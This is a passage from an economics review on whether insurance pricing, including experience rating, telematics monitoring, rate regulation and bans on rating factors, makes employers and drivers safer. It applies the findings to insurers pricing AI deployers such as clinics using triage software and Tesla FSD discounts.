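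Terry Thomason reviewed 14 studies of experience rating and safety in a chapter reprinted in *Workplace Injuries and Diseases* (Roberts, Burton and Bodah, 2005). Eleven found that experience rating improved safety, and Thomason thought the other three had weaker methods. One of those three found no benefit in Washington State, which gives even small firms discounts for good records. In *Systematic review of the prevention incentives of insurance and regulatory mechanisms*, Tompa, Trevithick and McLeod (2007) graded studies by quality and consistency. They found only "moderate evidence" that stronger experience rating reduces injuries, compared with strong evidence for citations and fines.

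### How large the effect is

In *Does Experience Rating Help Keep Workers Safe?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) used records from 2008 to 2019 held by California's workers' compensation rating bureau, where they worked. They first compared 5,309 employers just large enough to have become experience rated with 2,644 that were just too small. Claims per dollar of payroll fell 17% more among the newly rated employers in the first year. But this could have been chance, because most firms of that size had no claims in the four years studied.

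Another comparison covered 14,757 employers whose multiplier rose from below 1.00 to above it, by an average of 0.34. Their claims fell 3% more in the first year, and 8% more by the third, than those of other experience-rated employers of similar size and industry. Chance is unlikely to explain either difference.

An employer's multiplier usually jumps because of a bad year, which is partly bad luck. These employers had about 200 claims per $100 million of payroll in their worst year and 121 in the next, before the higher multiplier took effect. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured the response from the later year, which removes most of the recovery from bad luck. But 121 was still well above other employers' 86, so some of the later fall could be a slow return to normal. The bureau also runs the system it was evaluating.

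An 8% reduction in claims is hard for a single employer to notice. At a rate of 121 claims per $100 million of payroll, a firm with a payroll of $600,000 would have about 0.73 claims a year. Cutting that by 8% would prevent one claim roughly every 17 years.

### Fewer injuries or fewer reported claims

An employer can reduce its claims without preventing any injuries, by discouraging workers from claiming, contesting the claims they make, or not hiring people it thinks are likely to claim. Each of these can lower its premium as much as installing a safer machine would.

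Data on deaths help separate changes in safety from changes in reporting, because an employer may talk a worker out of claiming for a sprained wrist but can hardly hide a death. Thomason found four studies of how benefit levels affect deaths, and three of them linked higher benefits to fewer deaths. Higher benefits are linked to more reported injuries, but the pattern in deaths suggests that employers made work safer when accidents cost them more. One of the three, Moore and Viscusi's *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation* (1989), estimated that death rates would be more than 20% higher without workers' compensation. That estimate covers the whole system, and the effect of experience rating alone may be much smaller. Data on deaths also can't show how many of the missing minor claims were for real injuries.

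If firms were merely discouraging reporting, minor claims should fall first. In California, claims for injuries that kept people off work fell 11% more by the third year, compared with 8% more for all claims, which points towards prevention. However, an employer can also avoid a lost-time claim by giving an injured worker light duties. Ruser's earlier study found a weaker result for lost-workday injuries, which fits prevention less well.

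Hyatt and Kralj (1995) found that experience-rated employers in Ontario were more likely than others to appeal against decisions of the workers' compensation board. Employers with more money at stake were more likely to appeal, though appeals were few overall. Some appeals were presumably justified, since not every claim is genuine. Kralj (1994), in *Employer Responses to Workers' Compensation Insurance Experience Rating*, asked Ontario managers how experience rating had changed their behaviour. They reported doing more to manage claims and even more to prevent accidents, but they may have overstated prevention because it reflects better on them.

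Thomason and Silvana Pozzebon surveyed more than 450 manufacturers in Quebec on topics such as safety training, protective equipment and disputes over claims. Experience-rated firms did more to prevent accidents and also managed claims more aggressively. High-wage firms relied more on prevention to cut their claim costs than low-wage firms did. This evidence doesn't measure how much of the fall in claims is a fall in injuries, but neither prevention nor claims management is likely to account for all of it.

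### Drivers who agreed to be monitored

Car insurers can now monitor driving directly instead of waiting for accidents. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied a large American insurer that invited new customers to plug a device into their cars. The device recorded mileage, night driving, speed and hard braking for up to six months. Customers who signed up got an average of 4.6% off their first premium, and those who finished got a renewal discount that depended on their driving and averaged about 7%. Only 10% to 20% of those offered monitoring completed it. The records covered more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016.

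Monitored drivers had fewer claims than similar unmonitored drivers. They may have driven more carefully because the insurer was watching, or safer drivers may have been more likely to sign up. Jin and Vasserman could separate these effects because the device was removed after the first policy period. Drivers who had been careful only because they were monitored should then become less careful, while naturally safe drivers should stay safe.

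Monitored drivers took more care, and safer drivers were more likely to sign up for monitoring. After adjusting for the trend among unmonitored drivers, Jin and Vasserman found that each monitored driver had about 0.009 fewer claims during the monitored half-year than afterwards, a reduction of 23%. The device was in use for an average of 142 days, and they estimate that monitoring for the whole period would have cut claims by about 30%. The total gap between monitored and unmonitored drivers in that first period was 0.014 claims, so more careful driving explains about 64% of it. The rest came from safer drivers signing up.

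The insurer could also use the monitoring score to find differences between drivers that it had missed using age, accident history and credit records. Drivers who scored one standard deviation worse than average had 29% more claims in the next period, after the device was removed. The insurer could therefore afford to continue the discount at later renewals, even though drivers had stopped taking extra care. It was paying for evidence that someone was a safe driver, and people drove more carefully for a few months to provide that evidence.

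The 30% figure is probably too high for drivers in general, since people who expect to do well under monitoring are more likely to volunteer. Jin and Vasserman also cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the discount. Some of it might have happened without one, because the device beeped when it recorded bad driving and people may behave better when someone is watching.

Most customers refused monitoring, perhaps because the reward was too small. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average driver disliked being monitored as much as losing $93. If both discounts applied to the whole average six-month premium of $632, they would be worth about $73 over the first year. The insurer could have put more pressure on customers by charging unmonitored drivers extra. It did not, mainly because some state regulators dislike any price increase. Competition from other insurers would also have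 made this difficult.

### What decides the response

Employers seem to respond more when more money is at stake. In California, after a rise in the multiplier, claims fell by 2% at small employers (those with payrolls under $360,000) and by 8% at medium-sized ones. The state's average rate for construction in 2022, before insurers' expenses, was $4.60 per $100 of payroll. At that rate, a multiplier 0.34 higher would cost a builder with a $200,000 payroll about $3,100 a year, and one with a $600,000 payroll about $9,400. The smaller sum does not buy much training or equipment. Claims at large employers fell by only 5%, perhaps because many already pay part of each claim themselves.

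Construction firms responded most, with claims falling 15% by the third year. A high multiplier can cost them far more than the extra premium, because some projects accept bids only from contractors whose multiplier is below a set level, and a multiplier of 1.25 or more may lead to a state safety inspection. The 15% drop is therefore a response to the threat of lost work and inspections as well as to the price of insurance.

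Even a large saving may not change what buyers do if they give it little attention. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average driver could save $284 a year by changing insurer, yet most stay. Thomason cites research on American factories by John Scholz and Wayne Gray, who found that managers tend to act on safety when it becomes an urgent problem. An unexpected rise in accidents in one year led to fewer accidents in the next. A sudden increase in the premium may likewise make managers look at a problem they had been ignoring.

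How soon the reward arrives also matters. The monitored drivers heard a beep within moments and could earn a discount within six months. Employers wait much longer for accidents to affect their premiums, and in California the response took about three years to reach 8%. These cases differ in too many ways to prove that delay explains the gap. But experience rating can do very little about diseases that appear decades after a worker breathed in dust or fumes, because it is hard to establish which employer was responsible.

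Finally, the person who pays the premium must be able to reduce the risk. Jin and Vasserman looked only at policies covering one driver and one car, so the customer who received the discount was also the driver. An employer has less control, since it can buy machine guards and train its staff but cannot make every worker use the guards properly.

### A deployer that cannot change its model

In the running example, a firm gains $13,500 a year after paying a person to check the riskier decisions, which should be enough to get a manager's attention. A clinic one-hundredth the size, which buys triage software from a supplier and cannot alter the AI model inside it, would gain $135 a year from the same check. The evidence on small employers suggests that few such clinics would pay for it.

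Experience rating would change the clinic's premium too late to be much use. By the time a year's claims affected the premium, the supplier might have replaced the model several times, and the clinic would then be paying for the mistakes of software it no longer used.

The clinic controls part of its risk, since it can choose which patients the software assesses, who reviews the results, and whether to keep using it after a serious mistake. Suppose the supplier releases a worse version that raises the yearly chance of a $1 million claim from 10% to 15%, and that the check still prevents 30% of claims. The premium is then $187,500 without the check and $131,250 with it. A clinic that uses the check now pays more than one without it paid before the update, through no fault of its own. But the check now saves $56,250 in premium, up from $37,500.

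The premium can work this way only if the insurer knows the model has changed. If the insurer looks only at claims, it may not be able to tell a careful clinic with a bad supplier from a careless clinic with a good one.

The supplier can fix the model but does not pay the clinic's premium. Thomason describes how a cost can still reach the party that controls the risk. If a safe job pays $40,000 and a dangerous one carries a one-in-ten chance of a $10,000 loss, the employer offering the dangerous job should have to pay about $41,000 to attract workers, and it can save the extra $1,000 by making the job safer. Similarly, if an insurer charged a clinic $20,000 more for using one triage system than another, the supplier of the system with the higher premium would have to improve it or cut its price.

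But this works only if people know the risks and can leave. Even in the labour market, the evidence is mixed. Most studies find higher wages in jobs with a higher risk of death, but not in jobs with a higher risk of other injuries. A clinic might not know which AI system is riskier unless its insurer quoted a price for each, and moving its patient records to a new supplier might cost more than it would save on insurance.

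In a clinic, the manager who pays the premium is rarely the nurse who reviews the software's decisions. The monitored drivers returned to their old habits when the device came off, so a nurse whose work the insurer inspects once a year may take care mainly at inspection time. It would be harder to satisfy the insurer with a few weeks of good behaviour if there were continuous records of which decisions the nurse opened and changed.

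A deployer may also find it easier to hide mistakes than an employer does. An injured worker knows about the injury, while a patient whom the clinic wrongly sent home may never learn that software played a part. An insurer that based premiums on claims would therefore need a measure that the clinic could not influence by keeping quiet, like deaths in the workplace studies. Emergency admissions among patients the clinic had sent home might work, if hospitals could share the figures. If claims fell while those admissions stayed the same, the insurer would have reason to suspect that the clinic was reporting fewer mistakes rather than making fewer.

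## What happened to losses where regulators held premiums down

Employers and drivers take somewhat more care when their premiums reward it, so losses should rise when a regulator shrinks the reward. Comparing states is a poor way to test this, because rising losses may have led officials in some states to keep rates low by refusing increases.

Most of the evidence comes from workers' compensation in the 1980s and from car insurance in Massachusetts. Many states refused workers' compensation insurers the premium increases they wanted, which is mainly rate suppression. Massachusetts charged risky drivers less than they cost to insure and made other drivers pay the difference, which is mainly rate compression.

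### Workers' compensation in the 1980s

Between 1978 and 1989 the cost of workers' compensation benefits rose from $0.95 to $1.56 for every $100 of payroll. Harrington and Danzon followed 23 states and the District of Columbia from 1984 to 1990, and asked whether losses grew faster after regulators had held rates down. Their model is:

G = a + b + βX + γR + error

G is the yearly growth in a state's insured losses per $100 of payroll, which averaged about 7%. The term a is a constant for each state and b is a constant for each year. X stands for other influences, such as changes in benefit laws, and R measures rate suppression in the previous year. If suppression raises losses, γ should be positive.

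The state constant removes lasting differences between states, such as one having more logging than another. The year constant removes changes that affected every state at once. R comes from the year before, so a jump in losses this year cannot have caused it, but a surge lasting several years could still produce a misleading link between R and losses.

Harrington and Danzon measured suppression in two ways. The first compared the increase insurers requested with the increase regulators approved. If insurers asked for 20% and got 10%, the ratio is 1.20 ÷ 1.10, or about 1.09. The ratio averaged 1.06 in their sample and reached 1.69. The second was the residual market's share of premiums, which grows when insurers won't sell at the approved price. That share averaged 15% and reached 65%.

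Both have flaws. Insurers sometimes didn't file when they expected a refusal, so Harrington and Danzon carried the previous ratio forward if the filings before and after the gap suggested suppression. The industry's rating organisation may also have asked for more than it needed in states where it expected officials to cut the request.

They found that when the requested-to-approved ratio was 10% higher, losses grew 1.8 percentage points faster the next year. When the residual market share was 10 points larger, losses grew 3.7 points faster. These estimates come from separate equations, and adding them would count much of the same suppression twice.

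The extra growth would eventually stop, because losses tend to grow more slowly where they are already high. Harrington and Danzon estimate that each extra dollar of losses per $100 of payroll slows growth by about 15.5 percentage points a year. If one state's ratio stayed 10% above another's, its losses should rise until they were about 12 cents per $100 of payroll higher than the other's, where the two effects cancel out. That is roughly 7% of the average loss of $1.78. On this rough calculation, if a regulator held rates 10% below what insurers asked for, higher claims would eventually offset about two-thirds of the saving.

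Caution is warranted with these figures because the effect appears only after the adjustments. In the raw data, loss growth has almost no relationship with either measure of suppression (correlations of 0.03 and 0.05). This is probably because states that suppressed rates already had high losses, which would have grown more slowly without suppression.

The result also depends on a few small states. Without Rhode Island, the estimated effect of suppression is still positive, but chance could explain it. Without South Dakota it becomes considerably stronger, and with both states removed it is much the same as in the full sample. Harrington and Danzon left out Maine, where the ordinary market had collapsed, because the state had rewritten its benefits and its residual market halfway through the period. When they included it, the estimates shrank and became less certain. This counts a little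 against the theory, which should hold in a state known for suppression. Gaps in the data also excluded California, Texas, New York, Michigan and Pennsylvania.

### Safer employers leaving the market

Losses per $100 of insured payroll can rise without any workplace becoming more dangerous. Employers that can prove they are able to pay their own claims may self-insure, and safe employers have more reason to do so when their premiums help cover the residual market's deficit. If safe employers leave, those that still buy insurance are riskier on average.

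Harrington and Danzon had no direct data on self-insurance that they trusted, so they estimated it by subtracting insured payroll from each state's total payroll. The self-insured share grew faster where suppression was stronger. Adjusting for this lowered the estimate for residual market share from 4.2 points to the 3.7 given above, but hardly changed the estimate for the requested-to-approved ratio. So part of the rise in losses came from safer firms leaving to self-insure, but apparently not most of it.

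In *Workers' Compensation Rate Regulation* (2001), Danzon and Harrington compared rating classes, which group employers by the kind of work they do, within eight states from 1985 to 1991. Losses grew faster in classes where the residual market had covered more of the payroll the year before. The effect was larger among employers in the residual market than among those with ordinary policies. This fits the theory, because residual-market employers paid the least relative to their risk. But insurers also wanted these employers least, so some of them may have been becoming riskier anyway.

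Meanwhile, premiums rose faster in the ordinary market. Danzon and Harrington conclude that low-risk employers and insurers' own capital were subsidising small and high-risk firms. Suppression had therefore turned into compression. Their earlier state figures could not separate the two. A larger residual market at a given level of refused increases should mean more subsidy between employers, but residual market size and refused increases moved together too closely to isolate this effect.

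### Whether more workers got hurt

The extra losses that Harrington and Danzon found may mean that more workers were hurt, that workers reported more of their injuries, or that injured workers stayed off work longer. Thomason and colleagues describe an earlier version of the rating-class study, in which claims became both more frequent and more expensive where the residual market was larger. A rise in cost per claim therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the result doesn't show whether more workers were hurt or more injuries were reported.

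Thomason and colleagues looked at injuries directly, using the rate of injuries that caused lost working time between 1975 and 1995. States where insurers had to use common, approved rates averaged 8.6 injuries per 100 workers, compared with 8.3 in states that had deregulated prices the most. After adjusting for benefits, wages, unemployment and other differences, they found that regulation had "little, if any, effect" on injuries. Injuries also did not generally rise with the degree of suppression, measured by how much insurers' margins had shrunk the year before.

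Thomason and colleagues found one exception. In the most deregulated states, injury rates were lower than under full regulation, but the difference shrank after years in which insurers had done badly. They suggest that insurers with falling profits cut back on safety services. This is odd support for the theory, because regulators in those states had the least power over prices. Insurers' bad years there may have had more to do with competition than with regulators holding premiums down.

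Their measure of injuries could also miss some of the damage. To compare states fairly, they weighted each industry by its share of national employment, which would hide any growth in a state's dangerous industries caused by cheap insurance. The injury rates also include self-insured firms, whose costs rate regulation does not directly affect, and don't record how long injured workers were off work. Still, a large effect on ordinary workplaces should have shown up in 21 years of data.

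Barkume and Ruser (2001), in *Deregulating Property-Casualty Insurance Pricing*, did find an effect on injuries. According to Thomason and colleagues' account of an earlier version, the study used the injury logs that federal safety law requires, from 250,000 workplaces. Employers have reasons to leave injuries out of these logs, but the entries don't depend on whether anyone made an insurance claim. States that stopped insurers from setting rates jointly through a bureau and also dropped prior approval cut injury rates by at most 8.2%. States that took only the first step saw little change.

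Premiums in the states that took both steps fell by 13.7% in the long run. If regulators had been holding premiums below cost, freeing premiums should have raised them, at least at first, and Harrington and Danzon called an earlier version of this result puzzling. But Barkume and Ruser thought regulation might weaken safety through compression, which limits the price differences between safe and dangerous employers. A state can compress prices while keeping premiums too high overall, so suppression isn't needed to explain their result.

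*New estimates of the labor market effects of workers' compensation insurance* (Kaestner and Carroll, 1997) reported the opposite, that injury rates tended to be higher in deregulated states. This is the weakest of the three studies of injuries. It covers 1983 to 1988, and Harrington and Danzon point out that the few states that relaxed their laws all did so at the start of that period. The study therefore has almost no data from before the change. Its injury models also lack a constant for each state, so if a state had dangerous work and light regulation, it would look as if the light regulation had caused the injuries.

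Some of the disagreement probably comes from sorting states by what their laws say. *Workers' Compensation under Alternative Insurance Arrangements* (Thomason, Schmidle and Burton, 2001) finds that regulators tend to suppress rates when cover is scarce and prices are rising, but not when prices fall, so the same law can have opposite effects a few years apart. Harrington and Danzon avoided this problem by measuring what regulators did each year, though only for a period when costs were surging.

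### The Massachusetts system

Massachusetts had set car insurance prices since 1927. In 1977 it let insurers set their own, but premiums jumped and a record number of drivers complained, so the state took back control in 1978. Each year from then until 2008, after a public hearing, the insurance commissioner published a price list that every insurer had to use unless it got permission to charge less (Derrig and Tennyson 2011, *The Impact of Rate Regulation on Claims*).

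The list sorted drivers into only nine classes, based on their experience, their training and how they used the car, while the industry's standard plan has 217. State law banned age, sex and marital status as rating factors. The commissioner narrowed price differences further through tempering, which limited the differences between classes and between territories, and capping, which stopped any group's premium from rising much faster than the state average. Insurers could not refuse risky drivers or charge them extra for being in the residual market.

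In 2004 an inexperienced driver in Boston paid an average of $1,434 for compulsory cover, about $520 less than the cost-based price. An experienced driver outside Boston paid $527, including $26 towards other people's insurance, an amount few drivers would notice.

The state did keep a form of experience rating, the Safe Driver Insurance Plan, which added surcharges for accidents and traffic violations and gave discounts for clean records. These were percentages of the premium, so the subsidy made them smaller in dollars. A 10% surcharge would have cost the inexperienced Boston driver about $143, roughly a quarter less than the $195 it would have cost at the full price.

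### Higher claims in Massachusetts

Derrig and Tennyson compared liability claims per insured car in all 50 states from 1973 to 1998. Before the new system began, Massachusetts looked much like other states. Afterwards its claims were about 29% higher than expected, given its traffic, incomes, hospital costs, insurance laws and other features.

The 29% is Derrig and Tennyson's estimate for compression. During parts of this period, especially the mid-1980s, Massachusetts also held the general level of premiums too low, which is called suppression. To separate this out, they adjusted for each state's loss ratio (the share of premiums that insurers paid out in claims) in the previous year. Without that adjustment the excess was 44% to 48%, and they attribute the difference to other subsidies such as suppression. The split is rough because compression may also have raised the previous year's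 claims, so adjusting for that year's loss ratio may remove some of its effect.

The timing does not fit compression very neatly. The range of prices narrowed in 1978, but claims stayed close to the expected level until 1981. They were above it from 1982 to 1995, most clearly while the state was also suppressing rates, and the excess had gone by 1996, when insurers began offering discounts to the safest drivers. Drivers may have taken a few years to respond to the narrower prices. But Massachusetts also changed its injury compensation law in 1989 and opened an insurance fraud bureau in 1991, and the excess began to shrink about a year after the bureau started work. With only one state to study, nobody can be sure how much of the rise and fall prices caused.

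Derrig and Tennyson therefore compared Massachusetts towns, using claims from 1993 to 2004. By 2005 only 19 of the 360 towns were receiving a subsidy, mostly large ones with heavy traffic. Because the system was designed to help towns that were expensive to insure, comparing the level of claims would not show the subsidies' effect, so they compared how fast claims grew. They also allowed for the possibility that claims in the subsidised towns would have grown faster anyway.

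They found that where the subsidy was 10 percentage points larger, the cost of injuries to other people grew about 5 points faster over two years. Costs under comprehensive cover, which includes theft, grew about 2.6 points faster. The costs of damage to other people's property and of collision damage to the driver's own car grew no faster.

### Crashes, claims or riskier drivers

Collision and property damage costs did not rise in subsidised towns, which suggests that drivers there were not crashing much more often. If the subsidies had made people drive worse, vehicle damage should have risen along with injuries. Drivers, or the people they hit, seem to have been claiming more for each crash.

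In Massachusetts, the law gave people a reason to exaggerate injuries, and cheap insurance made doing so less costly. Someone hurt in a crash could sue for pain and suffering only if their medical bills passed a threshold, which a 1989 law raised from $500 to $2,000. More people than expected then had bills above $2,000, and visits to medical providers increased. Lawrence was the most extreme case, with 141 injury claims for every 100 accidents in 2002. After the fraud bureau stepped in, that figure fell to 60 by 2004, and payments fell from $48.6 million to $19.8 million.

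Towns with larger subsidies also acquired a riskier mix of drivers. Derrig and Tennyson used an index of the expected cost of each town's insured drivers, based on their classes. For injury cover, the index rose about 1.7 points faster over two years in towns with a subsidy 10 points larger. It also rose faster for the other four kinds of cover. The figures for claims growth already exclude this shift, so it adds to the extra injury costs rather than explaining them. The Massachusetts data support this effect more firmly than the other two possible effects.

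The few economists who have returned to the subject since 2015 have mostly studied who buys insurance. *Price Subsidies and the Demand for Automobile Insurance* (Su and Tennyson 2023) examines Massachusetts from 1990 to 2004, treating the gap between the regulated price and the actuarial price as a sign of risk that insurers knew about but could not charge for. Groups with more of this unpriced risk bought more insurance and had higher losses. Regulation caused this adverse selection, since insurers already had the information. The study does not show whether anyone drove less carefully.

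Evidence from other states is thinner. Derrig and Tennyson found no sign that ordinary rate regulation elsewhere had raised losses. Weiss, Tennyson and Regan (2010), in *The Effects of Regulated Premium Subsidies on Insurance Costs*, used data for all the states from 1980 to 1998. After accounting for why states choose to regulate, they found that regulation that systematically held down premiums was associated with higher costs and more frequent claims. That adjustment may explain why their results differ from Derrig and Tennyson's. Their definition covers regulation that lowers premiums for some or all drivers, so it mixes compression with suppression. A study of South Carolina, which Derrig and Tennyson summarise, also found that losses grew faster in counties where more drivers were in the residual market.

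None of these car insurance studies measures crashes directly, and claims can become more frequent even if crashes do not. There is good evidence that subsidies attract riskier drivers, fair evidence that subsidies lead to more or larger claims, and little evidence that subsidies cause accidents. The evidence that underpricing reduces safety is stronger in workers' compensation, where Barkume and Ruser found fewer recorded injuries after deregulation, but Thomason and colleagues found almost no effect over a longer period.

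### How much of this carries over to AI deployers

Some of these effects seem unlikely in liability insurance for businesses. Massachusetts drivers could profit from exaggerating their own injuries, but when a clinic's triage software harms a patient, the patient decides whether to make a claim, and the clinic's premium has little effect on that decision. A deployer might report more minor incidents to an insurer that could not raise its price, but those reports could be useful to an industry short of data.

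A riskier mix of buyers is more likely, because most deployers can choose whether to buy cover for AI. Texas employers can also choose whether to buy workers' compensation insurance. Cabral, Cui and Dworsky (2019), in *What is the Rationale for an Insurance Coverage Mandate*, found that a 10% rise in premiums there cut coverage by about 3%, and that adverse selection was not a compelling reason to make the insurance compulsory. That is mildly reassuring, but workers' compensation is a well-understood product, whereas a deployer often knows far more than its insurer about how it supervises an AI system.

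The effect on care depends on whether the premium already rewarded it. Most sizeable American employers already had experience rating in the 1980s, so when regulators held down the rate, they shrank an existing reward. A law firm whose insurer sets its AI premium by revenue alone has no such reward, so cutting its premium by 20% would not change its weak incentive to check the system's work. Holding down the premium could still make the firm less safe by leading the insurer to cut inspections or by encouraging riskier uses of AI.

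## What is lost when insurers may not price a measure of safety

A regulator can also weaken the reward for care without holding down premiums overall, by forbidding insurers to use information that would show who is careful. Such a ban weakens the reward more when it covers something buyers can change, such as how fast they drive or how often someone checks their AI system's decisions, than when it covers something they cannot, such as their sex or date of birth.

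### Traits and conduct

The best-known ban on pricing by a trait is the European Union's ban on pricing by sex. A 2004 directive required insurers to charge men and women the same, but let countries exempt insurers whose data showed that sex strongly affected the risk. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer group, challenged the exemption. In March 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck it down because it had no end date, which conflicted with the directive's aim of equal treatment. Since 21 December 2012, insurers in the EU have had to ignore sex when they price new policies.

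Suppose, with invented figures, that the average young man costs a car insurer $1,200 a year in claims and the average young woman $800. If the insurer charges 1.25 times expected claims, their premiums are $1,500 and $1,000. If the two groups are the same size and everyone must buy cover, a ban on pricing by sex moves both premiums to $1,250, so each man pays $250 less and each woman $250 more. The average claim cost stays at $1,000, because the lower price for women had not led anyone to drive more carefully.

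Suppose the same gap separates drivers who use their phones at the wheel from drivers who put them away. A ban on phone data again moves both premiums to $1,250, but it also ends a $500 reward for putting the phone away. If half the careful drivers go back to their phones, the average claim cost rises to $1,100 and everyone's premium to $1,375. The ban then saves the original phone users $125 instead of $250. The assumption that half would go back is a guess, and probably a high one, since drivers have other reasons not to crash.

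A ban on pricing a trait mostly moves money between buyers, while a ban on pricing a measure of conduct also removes an incentive to be careful. Economists have found that banning a trait can also harm safer buyers. Keith Crocker and Arthur Snow, in a 1986 paper on discrimination by category in insurance, considered insurers who cannot see how risky each buyer is but can see a trait linked to risk. Such insurers may sell cheap cover only in small amounts so that riskier buyers don't choose it, which leaves safer buyers with less insurance than they want. Using the trait eases this problem. Crocker and Snow showed that if insurers can observe the trait for free, the people who gain from its use gain enough to compensate those who lose. But nobody has to pay the compensation, so the result has not persuaded many people who pay more because of their sex.

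A ban on pricing by a trait can also move less money than its supporters expect. Amy Finkelstein, James Poterba and Casey Rothschild (2009) studied a hypothetical ban on pricing British retirement annuities by sex. An annuity turns savings into an income for life, and women get less income for the same savings because they live longer. The ban would move money from men to women, but insurers could respond by offering several contracts that appeal to people with different life expectancies. This could halve the transfer compared with a rule requiring insurers to sell everyone the same contract.

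Neither paper deals with incentives to take care, since buyers don't change their sex in response to annuity prices. Banning insurers from pricing a measure of conduct can have the same effects on who buys what, and it also removes an incentive to behave more safely. Crocker and Eric Bond studied this case in 1991 with habits such as smoking, and argued that pricing an observable habit can both sort buyers by risk and discourage the habit.

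Many rating factors fall between traits and conduct. People can move house or buy a less powerful car, but few do so to lower their premium. Banning insurers from pricing a trait may even strengthen the reward for conduct, because an insurer that has lost one way to predict claims has more reason to look at how people drive. For AI deployers, the closest equivalent to a trait is their type of business. If a state forbade insurers to charge clinics more than shops for AI cover, clinics would pay less and might automate more, but checking the system would still save them as much as before. If the state forbade insurers to ask whether anyone checks the system, checking would no longer lower the premium.

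### Why people want bans on conduct data

The usual argument for banning insurers from setting prices by traits such as sex is that a careful young man should not have to pay for other young men's crashes when he cannot change his sex. That argument counts against a ban on driving data, because the data let him show that he is careful. People who want to keep driving data out of insurance therefore mainly give other reasons.

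One reason to stop insurers from pricing driving scores is privacy. To score drivers, an insurer or its supplier has to collect a detailed record of where, when and how they travel. In Capitol Weekly's *Driving data bill stalls…again*, Carmen Balber of Consumer Watchdog warns that data brokers could identify drivers from their records even after a company had removed the names. Another reason is secrecy. Balber says California's law makes everything that goes into a premium public, while the formulas behind driving scores are private. Secrecy should also worry people who care mainly about safety, because drivers who don't know what lowers their score can't learn much from it.

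A third concern is that sharing data may not stay voluntary. Suppose 100 drivers cost an average of $1,000 each, and the 30 safest, who average $700, agree to monitoring. The other 70 average about $1,129. If the insurer charges each group its own average cost plus a 25% markup, the premium for drivers who declined rises from $1,250 to about $1,411, even without a surcharge for declining. Some of those 70 would be careful drivers who dislike monitoring.

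The measures can also be crude. The device in Jin and Vasserman's study recorded night driving, which is riskier than driving by day, but a hospital porter who works nights cannot easily avoid it.

Fairness is also a reason to let insurers use driving data. A conventional driving record depends on where the police look for violations. The California Legislature's *Consumer Driving Data Protection Act of 2026* (2026), a bill discussed below, cites a 2022 study by William Cai and colleagues that compared police stops with speeding measured by phones and cars. Police made more speeding stops in neighbourhoods with more non-White residents, even after the researchers adjusted for how much speeding took place. Premiums based on tickets will reflect some of that difference.

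Consent is a weaker safeguard when the insured AI deployer is a business. A driver who accepts monitoring gives up mostly their own privacy, but a clinic that sent its insurer a log of every triage decision would expose information about its nurses and patients, who have nothing to gain from the lower premium. Regulators would therefore have a better privacy case for limiting such logs than for limiting driving data. But for many purposes an insurer may need only the share of high-risk decisions that a nurse opened before the patient left, with no names attached.

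### Half price when the software drives

Car insurance is now close to a direct test of pricing the use of AI. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and responds to traffic lights, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over.

In January 2026 Lemonade, an American insurer that sells through an app, began charging about half as much per mile when FSD is engaged. The product started on 26 January in Arizona and a month later in Oregon (Claims Journal, *Lemonade Launching Autonomous Vehicle Insurance*, 2026). Lemonade has since added Colorado, Tennessee and Missouri. It launched the product in Missouri in September, together with its ordinary car insurance, and in October extended it to older Teslas that run a lighter version of the software (Lemonade, 2026).

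The insurer doesn't rely on the driver to report anything. With the customer's permission, Tesla sends it a record of which miles the car drove with FSD on. Lemonade describes the bill as a low base rate plus a few cents for each mile, halved for FSD miles:

bill = base + rate × (manual miles + ½ × FSD miles)

An invented policy that matches that description has a base of $50 a month and a rate of 6 cents a mile, so a month with 1,000 miles of driving costs $110. The last column shows the same bill with a 10% discount, the maximum that Tesla's own insurance business gives for FSD use.

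| Miles driven with FSD | Bill with half-price miles | Saving | Saving at Tesla's maximum of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $110 | none | none |
| 500 | $95 | $15 | $11 |
| 800 | $86 | $24 | $11 |
| 1,000 | $80 | $30 | $11 |

Halving the per-mile rate doesn't halve the bill, because the base rate stays the same. In this example, a driver who uses FSD for every mile saves 27%. FSD cost about $99 a month in early 2026, according to Lemonade's *What is Tesla FSD?*. At a saving of 3 cents a mile, a driver would need 3,300 FSD miles a month to cover the subscription, so the discount alone would not justify subscribing. It does save money for people who already have the software, and gives them a small reason to use it more.

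The last column tends to overstate the saving from Tesla's discount, because Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for Insurance* offers up to 10% off certain coverages only, not the whole bill. When the discount began in Arizona and Texas, Electrek reported that drivers got the maximum by using FSD for at least half their miles, so using it more earned them no further discount.

Tesla's other method uses its Safety Score, a number up to 100 that it calculates from how the car is driven. Tesla starts new customers at 90, updates the score every month, and adjusts the next month's premium to match. This is much faster than the three years a claims record usually takes to work through an employer's premium. Some states cap how far a change in the score can move the premium, which is a mild form of rate compression.

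Oddly, Tesla offers the smaller discount even though, as the manufacturer, it knows most about the system. It may be more cautious because it also pays the claims. It may also see less need to compete on price for people who already own its cars. Or state regulators may have approved a smaller discount than it wanted. Its published terms do not show which explanation is correct.

### What Californians cannot buy

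When setting prices, California insurers may use data from the car to count miles but not to judge how anyone drives. The restriction comes from regulations that the state's insurance department issued in 1989 to carry out Proposition 103. Those regulations define a driver's safety record as the state's file of traffic convictions and crashes in which the driver was mainly at fault.

The effect is visible in Tesla's list of discounts, where Tesla describes a benefit for using FSD in 14 of the 15 states, all but California. Californians can ask for a Safety Score, but only for educational purposes. They can instead earn the good-driver discount that state law requires, or a further "elite" discount after five years with no major violation and no at-fault crash. These discounts reward care, but a driver who starts putting the phone away today may wait years to benefit.

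Lemonade sells ordinary car insurance in California but does not offer half-price FSD miles there. This is weaker evidence about the rule's effect than Tesla's list, because Lemonade has been introducing the discount one state at a time, and some states with looser rules were also still waiting when it reached Colorado. Tesla sells insurance for the same cars using the same data in every state on its list, and only California lacks the discount.

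Other regulators can block such products without banning driving data. New York has allowed its use for several years, but Beinsure's *Tesla Insurance blocked in New York over Tesla-only auto coverage* (2026) reported in September that the state had rejected Tesla's application because the company proposed to insure only Teslas.

Assembly Bill 311 would have changed California's rule by letting drivers choose to establish their safety record with driving data instead of the state's file. Assemblymember Tina McKinnor first introduced the text as a different bill, then moved it into AB 311, which had previously concerned tenants who take in people at risk of homelessness.

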